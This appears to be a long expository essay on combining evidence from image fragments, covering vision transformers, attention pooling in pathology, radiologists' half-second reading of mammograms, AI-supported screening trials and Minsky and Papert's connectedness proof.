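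The last four networks in the table are vision transformers, which cut the picture into small patches and describe each one with a list of numbers. In each layer, a mechanism called self-attention updates every patch's list using information from the other patches. DINOv2-B/14 starts with 256 patches, each 14 pixels wide, which is smaller than the patches of the 17-pixel BagNet. It solves 61.1 per cent of the anagrams, while BagNet solves 1.4 per cent, so small fragments alone can't explain BagNet's failure.

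Doshi and colleagues tested whether DINOv2 depends on exchange between distant patches by restricting self-attention in one layer at a time. Performance on the anagrams dropped sharply when patches in a middle layer could use information only from neighbours one or two patches away, but hardly changed when they could use information only from patches further away.

Exchanging information isn't enough by itself, though. ViT-B/16, which learns a separate code for each position in the grid, also has self-attention but scores only 23.6 per cent. Doshi and colleagues tested versions that instead encode the patches' positions relative to one another, and the most common method of this kind raised the score to 51.4 per cent. A worker evidently helps more by reporting that her patch is to the left of another than by giving only the number of her square.

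The training also seems to matter. DINOv2 learned by making its output for a small crop of a picture match a second network's output for a larger crop. SigLIP and EVA-CLIP learned to match pictures with written captions. Doshi and colleagues think these tasks reward a network for relating parts to the whole, which is plausible, but the networks also differ in other ways, such as how much data they learned from. A follow-up paper, *When Models See Wholes* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026), found that the high-scoring networks preserve information about position deep into their layers, while the description of what each patch contains becomes richer as it takes in context from distant patches.

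All of these are image encoders, which turn a picture into numbers that a classifier or a larger model can use. General-purpose models that answer questions about pictures in words still do badly on some related tasks. *GestaltBench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 such models on 12 kinds of image with something hidden in them, such as an animal made of scattered black and white fragments or a word blended into a landscape. The models found the hidden thing 18.7 per cent of the time on average, and the best scored 29.7 per cent. Seven people averaged 66.4 per cent on a sample of the images. The models averaged 78.4 per cent on ordinary photographs of animals.

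These scores are weaker evidence about arrangement than the anagram scores, because a model that describes the landscape and misses the word may have given the more obvious reading of the picture. Pu and colleagues also excluded images whose hidden content people couldn't recognise, which gave people an advantage. Even so, the gap of nearly 37 points between people and the best model is too large to attribute confidently to this selection.

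### When one bad tile is enough

Pathologists diagnose cancer by looking at thin slices of stained tissue under a microscope. Scanned slides can be larger than 100,000 by 100,000 pixels, according to the survey *Artificial Intelligence for Colorectal Cancer Diagnosis*. A slide that size holds about 150,000 square tiles 256 pixels wide, though many may show only blank glass. Having experts mark the cancer on every slide is too expensive at that scale, so programs usually have to learn from one label for each slide.

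Researchers call this multiple-instance learning. Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, set it out as follows. A slide is a bag of $K$ tiles. Each tile has a label $y_k$, which is 1 if the tile contains cancer and 0 otherwise, but nobody knows these labels. The slide's label $Y$ is known, and it is positive if any tile is:

$$Y=\max_{k}\,y_k$$

The simplest program follows this rule directly. A network gives each tile a probability $p_k$ of containing cancer, and the slide's probability is the highest of them. This is maximum pooling:

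$$p_{\text{slide}}=\max_k\,p_k$$

A network can learn to score tiles even when only whole slides are labelled. If a slide is free of cancer, its highest-scoring tile must be a false alarm, so training lowers the score of tiles like that one. If the slide has cancer, training raises the score of its highest-scoring tile, which at first will often be the wrong one. But harmless tissue also appears on cancer-free slides, so training keeps pushing its score back down. Cancerous tissue appears only on slides with cancer, so over thousands of slides the scores of cancerous tiles should rise above the rest.

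This process is slow because the network learns from only one tile per slide. Maximum pooling also produces many false alarms on large slides. If each of the 10,000 tiles on a healthy slide has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a high score, and these errors are independent, about 63 per cent of such slides will have at least one high-scoring tile. Averaging the tile scores avoids this, but it can hide a small tumour. If 10 of 10,000 tiles contain cancer and the network scores them perfectly, they raise the slide's average by only 0.001.

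### Attention pooling, with four tiles

Ilse and colleagues proposed a learned combining rule. The network first describes each tile with a list of numbers $h_k$. A second, much smaller network reads this list and gives the tile an attention value $u_k$, which sets how much the tile will count. The combiner then takes a weighted average of the lists:

$$z=\sum_{k=1}^{K}a_k h_k,\qquad a_k=\frac{e^{u_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{u_j}},\qquad u_k=w^{\top}\tanh(Vh_k)$$

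The weights $a_k$ add up to 1, and the network learns $w$ and $V$. A final classifier uses the average $z$ to estimate the probability that the slide shows cancer.

Suppose, for simplicity, that a slide has four tiles, each described by a single number for how cancerous it looks. Tile C looks suspicious, and the small network gives it a high attention value.

| Tile | Description $h_k$ | Attention value $u_k$ | Weight $a_k$ | Contribution $a_kh_k$ |
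|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0 | 0.040 | 0.002 |
| B | 0.10 | 0 | 0.040 | 0.004 |
| C | 0.90 | 3 | 0.810 | 0.729 |
| D | 0.15 | 1 | 0.110 | 0.016 |

The contributions add up to 0.75. Maximum pooling would give 0.90 and a plain average 0.30. Attention pooling gives a value between them here, and where it falls depends on training. Real descriptions contain many numbers, so a tile's description can record both that its cells are crowded and dark and that the tissue is folded there. The small network can then learn to give folded tiles little weight, which maximum pooling on a single score cannot do.

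Ilse and colleagues compared the rules on two small collections of tissue images. One had 58 images of breast tissue, which they labelled malignant or benign and cut into 672 patches each. The other had 100 images of colon tissue, with each patch centred on a cell nucleus. An image counted as positive if it contained at least one nucleus from an epithelial cell, the type in which colon cancer starts. The table shows the percentage of images each rule classified correctly.

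| Combining rule | Breast | Colon |
|---|---|---|
| Highest patch score | 61.4 | 84.2 |
| Average patch score | 67.2 | 77.2 |
| Average description | 74.1 | 86.0 |
| Attention-weighted description | 74.5 | 90.4 |

Passing on descriptions instead of scores helped on both collections. The attention weights then added about four points on the colon images and almost nothing on the breast images, where the uncertainty was about two points. In another test, the network had to detect whether a bag of handwritten digits contained a 9. Attention pooling did clearly better with few training bags, but the rules did about as well once there were enough. A learned combiner seems most valuable when labels are scarce, as they often are in medicine.

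The weights also show where the evidence came from. On the colon images, patches with high weights largely matched the epithelial cells that experts had marked, although the network had never received those marks. A pathologist could check whether the few patches with the highest weights justify the answer, but she could not tell from them whether the network had missed something elsewhere.

In 2019, Gabriele Campanella and colleagues applied multiple-instance learning on a much larger scale, training a network on more than 30,000 slides of prostate, breast and skin tissue with only a label for each slide. *Unleashing the potential of digital pathology data by training computer-aided diagnosis models* gives the network's area under the curve as 0.986, which means that it ranks a random slide with cancer above a random slide without it 98.6 per cent of the time. The task suited the method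 well because the network only had to detect whether there was cancer anywhere on the slide, not identify its type.

### Letting the tiles exchange information

The output of attention pooling, like a sum of scores, does not depend on how the tiles are arranged. *Cracking Instance Jigsaw Puzzles* (2025) includes a short proof that shuffling the tiles leaves the output unchanged. Each attention value depends only on the tile's own description, so moving a tile changes neither its description nor its weight.

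In fact, Ilse and colleagues cite a theorem that covers every rule of this kind. Any combining rule that ignores the order of the tiles can take the form

$$S(X)=g\Big(\sum_{x\in X}f(x)\Big)$$

where $f$ turns each tile into a message and $g$ is some calculation on the total. For attention pooling, each worker can send $e^{u_k}h_k$ and $e^{u_k}$. The coordinator adds up both kinds of message separately and divides one total by the other. With the four tiles above, the totals are 18.6 and 24.8, and dividing them gives 0.75 again. A coordinator who can only add and then do one calculation is therefore surprisingly powerful, provided that the messages contain enough. If the messages include the tiles' positions, she can even use the arrangement, because moving a tile then changes its message.

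But $f$ may have to be very complicated, and it can be easier to let the tiles influence one another before adding them up. For example, glandular tissue in the colon is normal in the inner lining but can be a sign of invasive cancer if it lies deep in the muscle wall. A program can't tell which case it is seeing from a tile that contains only gland, but the neighbouring tiles can show whether muscle surrounds that tile.

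*ReaMIL* (2026) describes how the field moved in this direction. After attention pooling became standard, TransMIL added self-attention between tiles, the mechanism that lets patches exchange information in a vision transformer. Researchers also stopped training the tile network from scratch for each task. They now usually take one already trained on millions of tiles, keep it fixed, and train only the part that combines its descriptions of the tiles.

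*TICON* (2025) provides the clearest evidence that context helps. It updates each tile's description using the rest of the slide before attention pooling. This improved performance with every tile network tested, in an evaluation that included 25 tasks on one collection of slides. The comparison kept the tile networks and the kind of pooling the same, so most of the improvement should come from the added context and the training that went with it. TICON also did better than other whole-slide models, some of which were trained on far more slides.

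*GigaPath-Flash and GigaTIME-Flash* (2026) reports a similar result for a compact model that processes all of a slide's tiles together. On two slide-level tasks, this model did better than every model that described tiles separately and combined the descriptions by attention pooling. This is weaker evidence for exchange, because the models also used different tile networks and the comparison used only one training run per task.

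These results are too general to show which diagnoses benefit from exchange, or by how many points. The gain is probably small when the question is whether a slide contains any cancer at all, because one tile can be enough to answer that, and Campanella's network, which did not have to name the type of cancer, had already come close to a perfect score. Exchange might matter more for some tasks mentioned in the colorectal survey. Pathologists sometimes need to know how immune cells are distributed around a tumour, or whether cancer reaches the edge of the tissue that a surgeon removed, and both depend on where things are in relation to each other. Counting tumour buds, small clusters of cells breaking away from a tumour, is closer to simple addition, although a bud that lies across two tiles could easily be counted twice or missed.

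As with the anagrams, sharing information between tiles doesn't automatically show how they are arranged. A program that shares the tiles' descriptions but not their positions can learn that a slide contains both gland and muscle, but not that one lies inside the other.

### A fixed sum and a learned combiner

BagNet combines the scores from its patches with a fixed sum, so one patch's contribution doesn't depend on what the others show. The coordinator needs no knowledge of cats or fish, and anyone can check her work by adding the numbers again. However, the sum ignores how the parts are arranged, so a picture of five loose wheels would score highly as a bicycle.

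A slide model's combiner has learned how to use a summary of every tile. Even in plain attention pooling, a tile with a high score reduces the weight of all the others, so no tile has a fixed contribution. With self-attention, a tile's description can mean something different on another slide. This lets the model use context, but it makes the answer harder to check, because a supervisor can't tell what one tile contributed from that tile alone.

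Pathology still uses simple sums. *From Patches to Patients* (2026), a comparison of 19 tile networks, used two ways of combining tiles on whole slides: attention pooling, and a plain average of the descriptions followed by a linear classifier. If the descriptions are good enough, the average may need little further processing. In that case the tile networks do most of the recognition, much as BagNet's patch scorer does.

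During training, these programs learned what fur or a cancerous cell looks like from labels for whole photographs and whole slides, without anyone writing down a description.

The labels for tissue slides came from pathologists who had examined the slides, or from their recorded diagnoses. *Unleashing the potential* points out that hospitals often keep those diagnoses as free text, so a medical expert has to read each report before a program can learn from it. People don't have to explain how they recognise something for the patch scorers to learn it, but someone still has to recognise it to label the examples. This seriously limits the method for supervising AI on tasks that no single person can judge, because there may be nobody who can supply the labels.

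## Reading mammograms at a glance and region by region

A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast. A cancer may take up only a tiny part of the image, as on a tissue slide. Radiologists, the doctors who interpret these images, search for small signs of disease, but they also compare each image with others of the same woman. Some say that certain mammograms look "bad" to them before they have found anything wrong. Psychologists have tested this impression by showing radiologists whole mammograms, or pieces of them, for half a second.

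### Four images and the years before

A screening exam has four images, showing each breast once from above and once from the side (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2020, *An interpretable classifier for high-resolution breast cancer screening images*). The radiologist looks for masses, distorted tissue, specks of calcium, and areas that look different in the two breasts. If something seems suspicious, the woman has more imaging and perhaps a biopsy.

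The images in that study measure 2,944 by 1,920 pixels, enough for about 86 squares, each 256 pixels wide. A worker who saw only one square might well recognise a small mass with a jagged edge, but she could not make any of the comparisons that a radiologist makes.

One comparison is between the two views of the same breast. An X-ray flattens the breast, so a pale patch may be a mass or just several layers of normal tissue, and the second view can help show which. But radiologists can rely on the second view too much. The review *Why we still miss breast cancers* reports that 9 to 38 per cent of breast cancers may appear in only one view, and that readers often dismiss them as normal tissue or harmless asymmetry. A worker who saw only one view couldn't dismiss a cancer because it was missing from the other.

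Radiologists also routinely compare the left breast with the right, according to *A Hybrid CNN-VSSM model for Multi-View, Multi-Task Mammography Analysis* (2025). A worker who sees only part of one breast's image can't detect an asymmetry between the two.

Earlier mammograms show whether something has changed. Radiologists usually worry less about a patch that has looked the same for years than about a new one, but a stable appearance can mislead them too. In one case that Shen and colleagues describe, a 59-year-old woman had an asymmetry that looked unchanged, and the radiologist judged it benign. An ultrasound on the same day found a 1.2-centimetre mass, and a biopsy showed it was an invasive cancer.

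Even within a single image, the arrangement can matter. Specks of calcium are common in both harmless and cancerous tissue, but specks that follow the path of a milk duct strongly suggest cancer. A worker who sees three specks in her square can't tell whether they belong to such a line unless somebody combines her report with her neighbours'.

A designer could restore some of these comparisons by giving each worker matching regions from both breasts. *Mammo-FM* (2025) includes a roughly similar program, which scores the difference between the left and right breasts at each location and takes the highest score as the result for that pair of images. However, the network processes each whole image first, so its description of a location may include information from elsewhere in the image.

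*Longitudinal Multi-View Breast Cancer Risk Prediction* (2026) measured how much the second view and earlier scans improve a program that predicts which women will develop cancer in the following years. The program's score is the percentage of pairs of women in which it gives the higher risk to the one who develops cancer sooner, so guessing would score 50. The version with both views and earlier scans scored 80.1, compared with 77.8 without earlier scans and 70.8 with only one view. In a second set of tests, earlier scans added only 0.3 to 1.1 points. These gains are approximate because the versions also differed slightly in their training. Detecting an existing cancer is also a different task from predicting a future one.

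A program can do well at detection without earlier scans. *ESR Essentials*, the European Society of Breast Imaging's recommendations, mentions one that had no earlier scans and still outperformed 61 per cent of 101 radiologists.

### What radiologists can tell in half a second

In 2013, Karla Evans, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed radiologists mammograms for between a quarter of a second and two seconds. The radiologists could tell normal mammograms from abnormal ones better than chance, while people without their training could not. But when asked to mark the abnormality on an outline of the breast, the radiologists did no better than guessing.

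Evans, Haygood and colleagues reported four further experiments in 2016, in *A half second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases*. The 49 radiologists were breast specialists, and most read thousands of mammograms a year. The images came from 120 women, half of whom had cancer. The researchers chose subtle masses and distortions and left out calcium specks, because noticing a bright white spot quickly would be unsurprising. Each image appeared for half a second, long enough to look at perhaps two places, and the radiologists then rated how likely it was to be abnormal.

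The researchers measured performance by a quantity called $d'$ ("d-prime"):

$$d'=z(H)-z(F)$$

Here $H$ is the share of abnormal images that a radiologist flags as abnormal, and $F$ is the share of normal images that she flags. The function $z$ turns each share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Guessing gives a $d'$ of 0. A radiologist who flags 72 per cent of the abnormal images and 28 per cent of the normal ones has a $d'$ of about 1.17.

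The table shows how well radiologists distinguished each kind of image from similar images of healthy women. The last column converts $d'$ into the percentage of correct answers, assuming half the images are normal and both kinds of error are equally common.

| Shown for half a second | $d'$ | Correct (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Both breasts, one with a tumour | 1.14 | 72 |
| One breast with a tumour | 1.16 | 72 |
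| One breast, tumour in the other | 0.59 | 62 |
| Patch with a tumour | 1.47 | 77 |
| Patch without a tumour, same breast | 0.33 | 57 |
| Patch without a tumour, opposite breast | 0.40 | 58 |

The most surprising result is in the third row, where radiologists did better than chance on a breast with no visible tumour, when the only tumour was in the other breast, which they couldn't see.

Radiologists did about as well with one breast as with two, so comparing the sides seems to add little at a glance. When the researchers paired breasts from two different women, $d'$ fell from 1.14 to 0.66. Evans and colleagues conclude that symmetry may help but isn't necessary. The mismatched pairs may also have confused the radiologists, since seeing a single breast caused no such drop.

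The radiologists still couldn't locate the tumours. When they saw both breasts, 21 per cent of their clicks landed in the right region, which wasn't significantly different from the 18 per cent expected by chance.

The radiologists might have been judging tissue density, since dense breasts carry a higher risk of cancer. Their ratings barely correlated with other radiologists' ratings of density, but the whole-breast results don't entirely rule this out, because density could in principle have produced a score as high as the one for the opposite breast. Density can't easily explain the results for patches, because density ratings of the patches didn't distinguish women with cancer from those without it.

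In another experiment, radiologists viewed filtered images. They did almost as well with only the fine detail ($d'$ of 0.97, against 1.06 for the unfiltered images), but much worse with only the coarse pattern (0.26). A worker would therefore need to see her region at high resolution, and a blurred picture of the whole breast would be a poor substitute.

### Adding up the patches

Each patch in the experiment covered about an eighth of a breast. If eight patches provide independent evidence of equal strength, and someone adds it up, the combined sensitivity is

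$$d'_{\text{breast}}=\sqrt{8}\times d'_{\text{patch}}\approx 2.83\times d'_{\text{patch}}$$

The two kinds of tumour-free patch then give 0.93 and 1.13. Evans and colleagues made a similar calculation and noted that the result roughly equals or somewhat exceeds radiologists' scores for whole breasts. Weak evidence in every region could therefore, in principle, account for the whole impression.

But the whole breasts in that comparison contained tumours, and the patches didn't. The opposite breast makes a fairer comparison. Eight independent patches from it should together give 1.13, but radiologists who saw the whole breast scored only 0.59. About two independent patches would give that score, since $(0.59/0.40)^2\approx2.2$. Neighbouring regions may carry much the same evidence, as squares showing the same lawn do, or radiologists may be unable to take in all eight regions in half a second.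 The estimate is rough because different radiologists did the two experiments.

If the radiologists ran out of time, eight workers who each view one patch could do better than one radiologist glancing at the whole breast. The workers should at least do about as well if the patches repeat the same evidence. Nobody in these experiments combined different radiologists' ratings of patches, the way Parikh combined people's labels for blocks of photographs.

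### Mammograms from years before the cancer

If healthy-looking tissue contains a sign of cancer elsewhere, it might also be there before a tumour appears. In *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer before any overt signs* (2018), Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues showed 23 radiologists 200 images of single breasts for half a second each. Forty of the images showed no visible sign of cancer but came from women who later developed it.

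Brennan and colleagues measured performance by the area under the curve, on which guessing scores 0.5. The median was about 0.81 for breasts with cancer and 0.65 for the opposite breast. For the earlier mammograms it was only 0.56, but 20 of the 23 radiologists scored above 0.5. The result remained significant when they removed the two images with the highest ratings, so it didn't depend on one or two odd images.

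Evans, Culpan and Wolfe (2019) repeated the test in *Detecting the “gist” of breast cancer in mammograms*, using mammograms taken three years before a cancer became visible. American radiologists, British radiologists and British radiographers trained to read mammograms all had a $d'$ of 0.21 or 0.22, which corresponds to about 54 per cent correct.

In ordinary screening, such images would be mixed with visible cancers. When the researchers mixed them, 18 other radiologists could no longer reliably pick out the women who would develop cancer ($d'$ of 0.13). The six who worked only in breast imaging, and read 6,000 to 8,000 mammograms a year, scored 1.0, almost as high as for visible cancers. This figure is hard to trust because, for the whole group to average 0.13, the other twelve must have averaged about −0.3, meaning they found the healthy women more suspicious than those who would develop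 cancer. The researchers picked out the six after seeing the results, and they recommend repeating the test with experts chosen in advance.

Radiologists' first impressions also vary a good deal. In *Reliability of radiologists’ first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, 39 radiologists rated the same images twice. Only 13 did so consistently enough to meet the study's minimum standard, and agreement between radiologists was poor. More time doesn't seem to help much. *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* (Raat, Farr and colleagues, 2021) found no consistent difference between half a second and unlimited viewing.

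These results are all much weaker than those of a full reading. According to figures cited by Shen and colleagues, radiologists in community practice detect 86.9 per cent of cancers and correctly clear 88.9 per cent of women without cancer, which corresponds to a $d'$ of about 2.3. At the same rate of false alarms, a $d'$ of 1.16 would mean detecting 48 per cent of cancers. Judging from the opposite breast would detect 26 per cent, and judging from a mammogram taken three years earlier would detect 16 per cent. Flagging women at random would catch 11 per cent. The tumours in the glance experiments were unusually subtle, so the gap between a glance and a full reading is probably somewhat smaller for visible tumours.

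A weak signal can still be useful if it adds new information. *Global processing provides malignancy evidence complementary to the information captured by humans* reports that first impressions contain evidence that people and machines don't capture through detailed inspection. Evans and colleagues suggest treating the impression as a risk factor, like breast density, that might lead to closer monitoring.

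### A holistic impression or a texture

Many researchers describe the glance as holistic, much as psychologists describe the perception of faces. Harold Kundel and Calvin Nodine proposed that a radiologist takes in the whole image for about a second before searching it. *Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance* describes some of their evidence. Experienced radiologists noticed more than 70 per cent of abnormalities in X-rays shown for a fifth of a second, and in a later study radiologists looked directly at two-thirds of the cancers within the first second of viewing a mammogram. If this ability depends on seeing the whole image, dividing the image among workers would destroy the ability.

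The speed of experts' eyes doesn't prove that, however. The review *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* notes that attention can move faster than the eyes, and that simple features attract it. Someone looking for a lung nodule is drawn to small, white, round things. A worker whose region contained the nodule could notice those features too.

These experiments may also test a different ability from those of Evans and colleagues, whose radiologists sensed that something was wrong but couldn't find it. The other interpretation of that result is that cancer goes with a slight difference in texture throughout both breasts. Evans and colleagues suggest that genes that make cancer more likely may also alter the tissue. If so, each worker would still have some of the evidence after the image was split.

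Semizer, Michel and colleagues (2018) tested this interpretation in *Texture as a Diagnostic Signal in Mammograms*. They used a texture-synthesis algorithm, as Brendel and Bethge did with photographs, to make artificial patches of breast tissue with the same texture statistics as real ones. Radiologists then rated real and artificial patches after half a second. For tissue without a visible tumour, the area under the curve was 0.65 with real patches and 0.66 with artificial ones. When the original patch contained a tumour, the figures were 0.83 and 0.71, so radiologists used something in real tumours that the texture statistics did not capture.

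The closeness of 0.65 and 0.66 is weaker evidence than it seems. Semizer and colleagues adjusted each radiologist's scores to fit her own pattern of ratings, which can raise the area under the curve even when she is guessing. Only two of the 11 radiologists who saw tumour-free tissue did significantly better than chance with real patches, and none did with artificial ones. If most people are close to guessing in both conditions, their scores will be similar.

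Still, the results for patches and for the opposite breast are much more consistent with a texture than with an impression that only a whole image can give. *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists’ first impression* reports that texture measurements can predict how radiologists will rate a mammogram at a glance. Workers could probably preserve this signal if they were experienced readers and reported how suspicious their patches looked, even when they were very unsure. Yes-or-no answers would lose much of it.

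Radiologists can't say what the texture is, but the workers wouldn't have to explain what they saw, because the coordinator would only add up their ratings. However, someone checking the total would have no visible abnormality to inspect.

### How programs join regions and whole images

Programs that read mammograms have to find details a few pixels wide in images of millions of pixels. Shrinking the image would blur calcium specks and the edges of masses, but a program that looked only at small patches would miss the overall pattern of the tissue.

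Some programs classify patches without using the rest of the mammogram. *Optimizing Breast Cancer Detection in Mammograms* (2025) describes one that distinguished normal from abnormal patches with an area under the curve of 0.934, but benign from malignant abnormalities with only 0.769. The two tests used different collections of images, so the drop may not be entirely due to the second task being harder. A patch may also contain enough information to detect an abnormality but not enough to tell whether it is malignant.

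Shen and colleagues built a system called GMIC that uses both patches and the whole image. A small network first processes the whole image and scores 1,380 locations for signs of cancer and for benign abnormalities. The system then cuts out the six squares with the highest total scores at full resolution. Each is 256 pixels wide, and together they cover about 7 per cent of the image. A larger network extracts features from each square, and attention pooling combines them. Finally, the system joins the result to a summary of the whole image and estimates the probability of cancer.

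The first network learns from labels that record only whether a breast has cancer, not where. It averages the scores of the highest-scoring few per cent of locations, a compromise between averaging all the scores and taking only the highest. At 1 per cent, for example, it averages the scores of about 14 of the 1,380 locations.

Shen and colleagues compared several programs on 14,148 exams:

| Program | Area under the curve |
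|---|---|
| ResNet-34 with its usual final layer | 0.736 |
| ResNet-34, averaging its highest-scoring locations | 0.889 |
| Whole-image network | 0.827 |
| Whole-image network plus a patch classifier | 0.886 |
| GMIC | 0.913 |
| GMIC, average of five trained versions | 0.930 |

The third and fourth rows show most directly what patches add. The whole-image network takes in all four images of an exam. Its result rose from 0.827 to 0.886 when it also received maps from a separate classifier that had scored the images patch by patch. The comparison doesn't include the patch classifier alone, so we can't tell from it how much the whole image adds to the patches. The patch classifier was also trained with extra information, in the form of radiologists' outlines of the abnormalities.

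The programs in the first two rows use the same kind of network but different combining rules. Changing the last step so that the answer is based on the most suspicious locations raised the result by 0.153.

GMIC makes none of the radiologist's comparisons between images. It scores each image separately and averages the scores for the two views of a breast, without using images of the other breast or from earlier years. It still did better than the whole-image network that uses all four images, although the two systems differ in other ways. Most of the information it needs to detect cancer is evidently in single images. But the six squares it examines within an image aren't like the fragments given to isolated workers, because a network that has processed the whole image selects them.

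In a test on 720 exams, GMIC reached 0.891, while 14 readers, most of them experienced radiologists, averaged 0.778. The readers had no earlier scans or medical histories, so they probably did worse than usual. A majority vote among them detected 76.8 per cent of cancers and correctly cleared 94.6 per cent of breasts without cancer. At the same rate of detection, GMIC cleared 83.6 per cent. Combining the readers' opinions helped a great deal, but every reader had seen all four images.

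### The Swedish trial

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the control group, two radiologists read every exam. In the other group, an AI program gave each exam a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the exams that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The program also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas.

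Screening detected 80.5 per cent of cancers with AI support and 73.8 per cent without it. The total in each group includes cancers found at screening and interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed later, either before the next screening was due or within two years of the last one. Specificity, the share of women without cancer who got a negative result, was 98.5 per cent in both groups.

Interval cancers were slightly rarer with AI support (1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76), but the difference could easily be due to chance. The published rates imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Most of the additional 1.4 would therefore probably not have shown up as interval cancers, so the higher percentage doesn't mean that interval cancers fell by as much as detection rose. Finding these additional cancers sooner may still help some women.

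The trial compares two ways of reading mammograms but doesn't test reading from fragments. The program decided how many radiologists should read each exam, but the radiologists in both groups saw the whole exam.

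## Patterns that no single fragment shows: connected figures and correlated columns

A patch of healthy-looking breast tissue gives a radiologist a little evidence about whether the woman has cancer, and a coordinator could add up such evidence from many patches. For some other patterns, no single fragment gives any evidence, although the fragments together determine the answer. Two examples are whether all the lines in a drawing are connected and whether two columns of a table are correlated. Both have exact definitions, so mathematicians can prove what separate workers can and can't find out.

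### Three bars and two caps

In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) studied machines that make decisions by adding up evidence from many small tests. Frank Rosenblatt had popularized these machines, called perceptrons, about a decade earlier. Minsky and Papert proved that if each test covers only a small region, no perceptron can tell whether a figure is connected, meaning that you can get from any part of it to any other without leaving the ink.

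Suppose each worker sees one small region and sends a score of any size. The coordinator adds up the scores and answers "connected" if the total is above a threshold $\theta$. No choice of scores and threshold gives the right answer for all four of the following drawings. Each has three long horizontal bars, one above another. A short cap at the left end joins either the top two bars or the bottom two, and a cap at the right end does the same. If the caps join different pairs, the figure is connected. If they join the same pair, the third bar is separate.

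The bars are so long that no worker sees both ends. Write $L_{\text{top}}$ for the total score of the workers near the left end when the cap there joins the top two bars, and $L_{\text{bottom}}$ for their total when it joins the bottom two. Define $R_{\text{top}}$ and $R_{\text{bottom}}$ in the same way for the right end. All the other workers see the same thing in all four drawings, so their total is a constant, $M$. To be right every time, the coordinator needs scores that satisfy

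$$\begin{aligned}
L_{\text{top}}+R_{\text{top}}+M&\le\theta &&\text{(disconnected)}\\
L_{\text{bottom}}+R_{\text{bottom}}+M&\le\theta &&\text{(disconnected)}\\
L_{\text{top}}+R_{\text{bottom}}+M&>\theta &&\text{(connected)}\\
L_{\text{bottom}}+R_{\text{top}}+M&>\theta &&\text{(connected)}
\end{aligned}$$

Adding the two lines for the disconnected drawings gives

$$L_{\text{top}}+L_{\text{bottom}}+R_{\text{top}}+R_{\text{bottom}}+2M\le2\theta$$

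Adding the two lines for the connected drawings gives the same left-hand side, but now it has to be greater than $2\theta$, so no scores can satisfy both conditions.

The problem also appears if both caps start at the top. Moving either cap to the bottom must raise the total above the threshold. Moving both raises the total by both amounts, so the coordinator calls the last drawing connected when it isn't.

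This holds however the workers choose their scores, so more skilled workers wouldn't help. Training the perceptron wouldn't help either. It can learn its weights from examples, and a theorem guarantees that it will eventually find weights that work if any exist, but here none do.

If the four drawings are equally common, each cap joins the top bars in half of the connected drawings and half of the disconnected ones. Every worker's likelihood ratio is then 1, so her evidence adds zero in the additive formula from the introduction. The fragments also aren't independent given the answer, since anyone who knows the answer and one cap can work out the other.

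### What a sum of local scores can recognise

Two years before the book, Minsky and Papert (1967), in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, listed some figures that a sum of local scores can recognise. To recognise a triangle, each worker scores 1 for a corner and a huge number for anything a triangle can't contain, such as the loose end of a line. A total below 4 means the picture contains exactly one triangle or is blank. If the workers accept only right-angled corners and the threshold is 5, the same method recognises rectangles, but it can't tell which of them are squares.

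The method works because a worker who sees a loose end can rule out a triangle, much as one tile can prove that a slide contains cancer. A disconnected figure may contain no small region that proves it is disconnected. When both caps join the top bars, every small region of the drawing also occurs in one of the connected drawings.

Local scores can even count the parts of a figure, provided that it has no holes. Minsky and Papert use a relation due to Euler. On a grid of pixels, the number of black pixels, minus the number of pairs of black pixels that share a side, plus the number of all-black two-by-two blocks, equals the number of separate parts minus the number of holes. No worker has to see more than four pixels. This method still can't tell which of the three-bar drawings are connected, because the result is 1 for all four. If the two caps join the same bars, the drawing has two parts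 and one hole, and if they join different pairs of bars, it has one part and no hole.

The single threshold is partly the cause. If the worker at each end sends 1 when her cap joins the bottom bars and 0 when it joins the top ones, the total is 1 for the connected drawings and 0 or 2 for the others. A coordinator who checked for a total of exactly 1 would get all four right. Minsky and Papert show that a single threshold can't even recognise a picture with exactly one black dot when each worker sees a small region, although anyone who could count the dots could do it easily. But checking for a total of 1 works here only because the coordinator knows in advance that there are three bars and two caps. In other drawings the lines can run anywhere, and she has to find out where each one leads.

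A weighted sum could recognise connectedness only if the fragments were very large. Minsky and Papert also considered tests that can each use a limited number of pixels from anywhere in the picture. According to Wang (2000), the limit needed to recognise connectedness grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of pixels in the picture. For a grid of 100 by 100 pixels whose opposite edges are joined, Minsky and Papert put the limit at many hundreds of pixels.

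### Reporting which lines meet

Minsky and Papert's 1967 paper describes a program that recognises whether a figure is connected while looking at only a few pixels at a time. Connectedness belongs to the whole figure and to none of its parts, so it might look like one of von Ehrenfels's Gestalt qualities, but Minsky and Papert didn't draw that conclusion. They wrote that one of their aims was to dispel a "holistic" or "Gestalt" misconception in engineering.

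The program scans the pixels in a fixed order. When it moves from a white pixel to a black one, it follows the edge of the black area. If it meets a pixel that comes earlier in the order, the area belongs to a part it has already visited. If it gets back to where it started without meeting one, it has found a separate part, and the figure is disconnected. The program has to store only two positions at a time, which takes about 40 bits for a picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels.

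The program can do this because it decides where to look next based on what it has just seen. Workers with fixed tiles can't choose where to look, but they can solve the problem by sending something other than a score. Each worker lists the lines that cross the border of her tile and reports which are joined inside it. The coordinator then merges any groups that share a crossing.

To try this on the bars, cut the drawing into a left, a middle and a right tile. Call the three crossings on the border between the left and middle tiles A1, A2 and A3, from top to bottom, and those between the middle and right tiles B1, B2 and B3. If the left cap joins the top bars and the right cap joins the bottom bars, the workers report:

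| Tile | Joined inside the tile | Alone |
|---|---|---|
| Left | A1 and A2 | A3 |
| Middle | A1 and B1; A2 and B2; A3 and B3 | none |
| Right | B2 and B3 | B1 |

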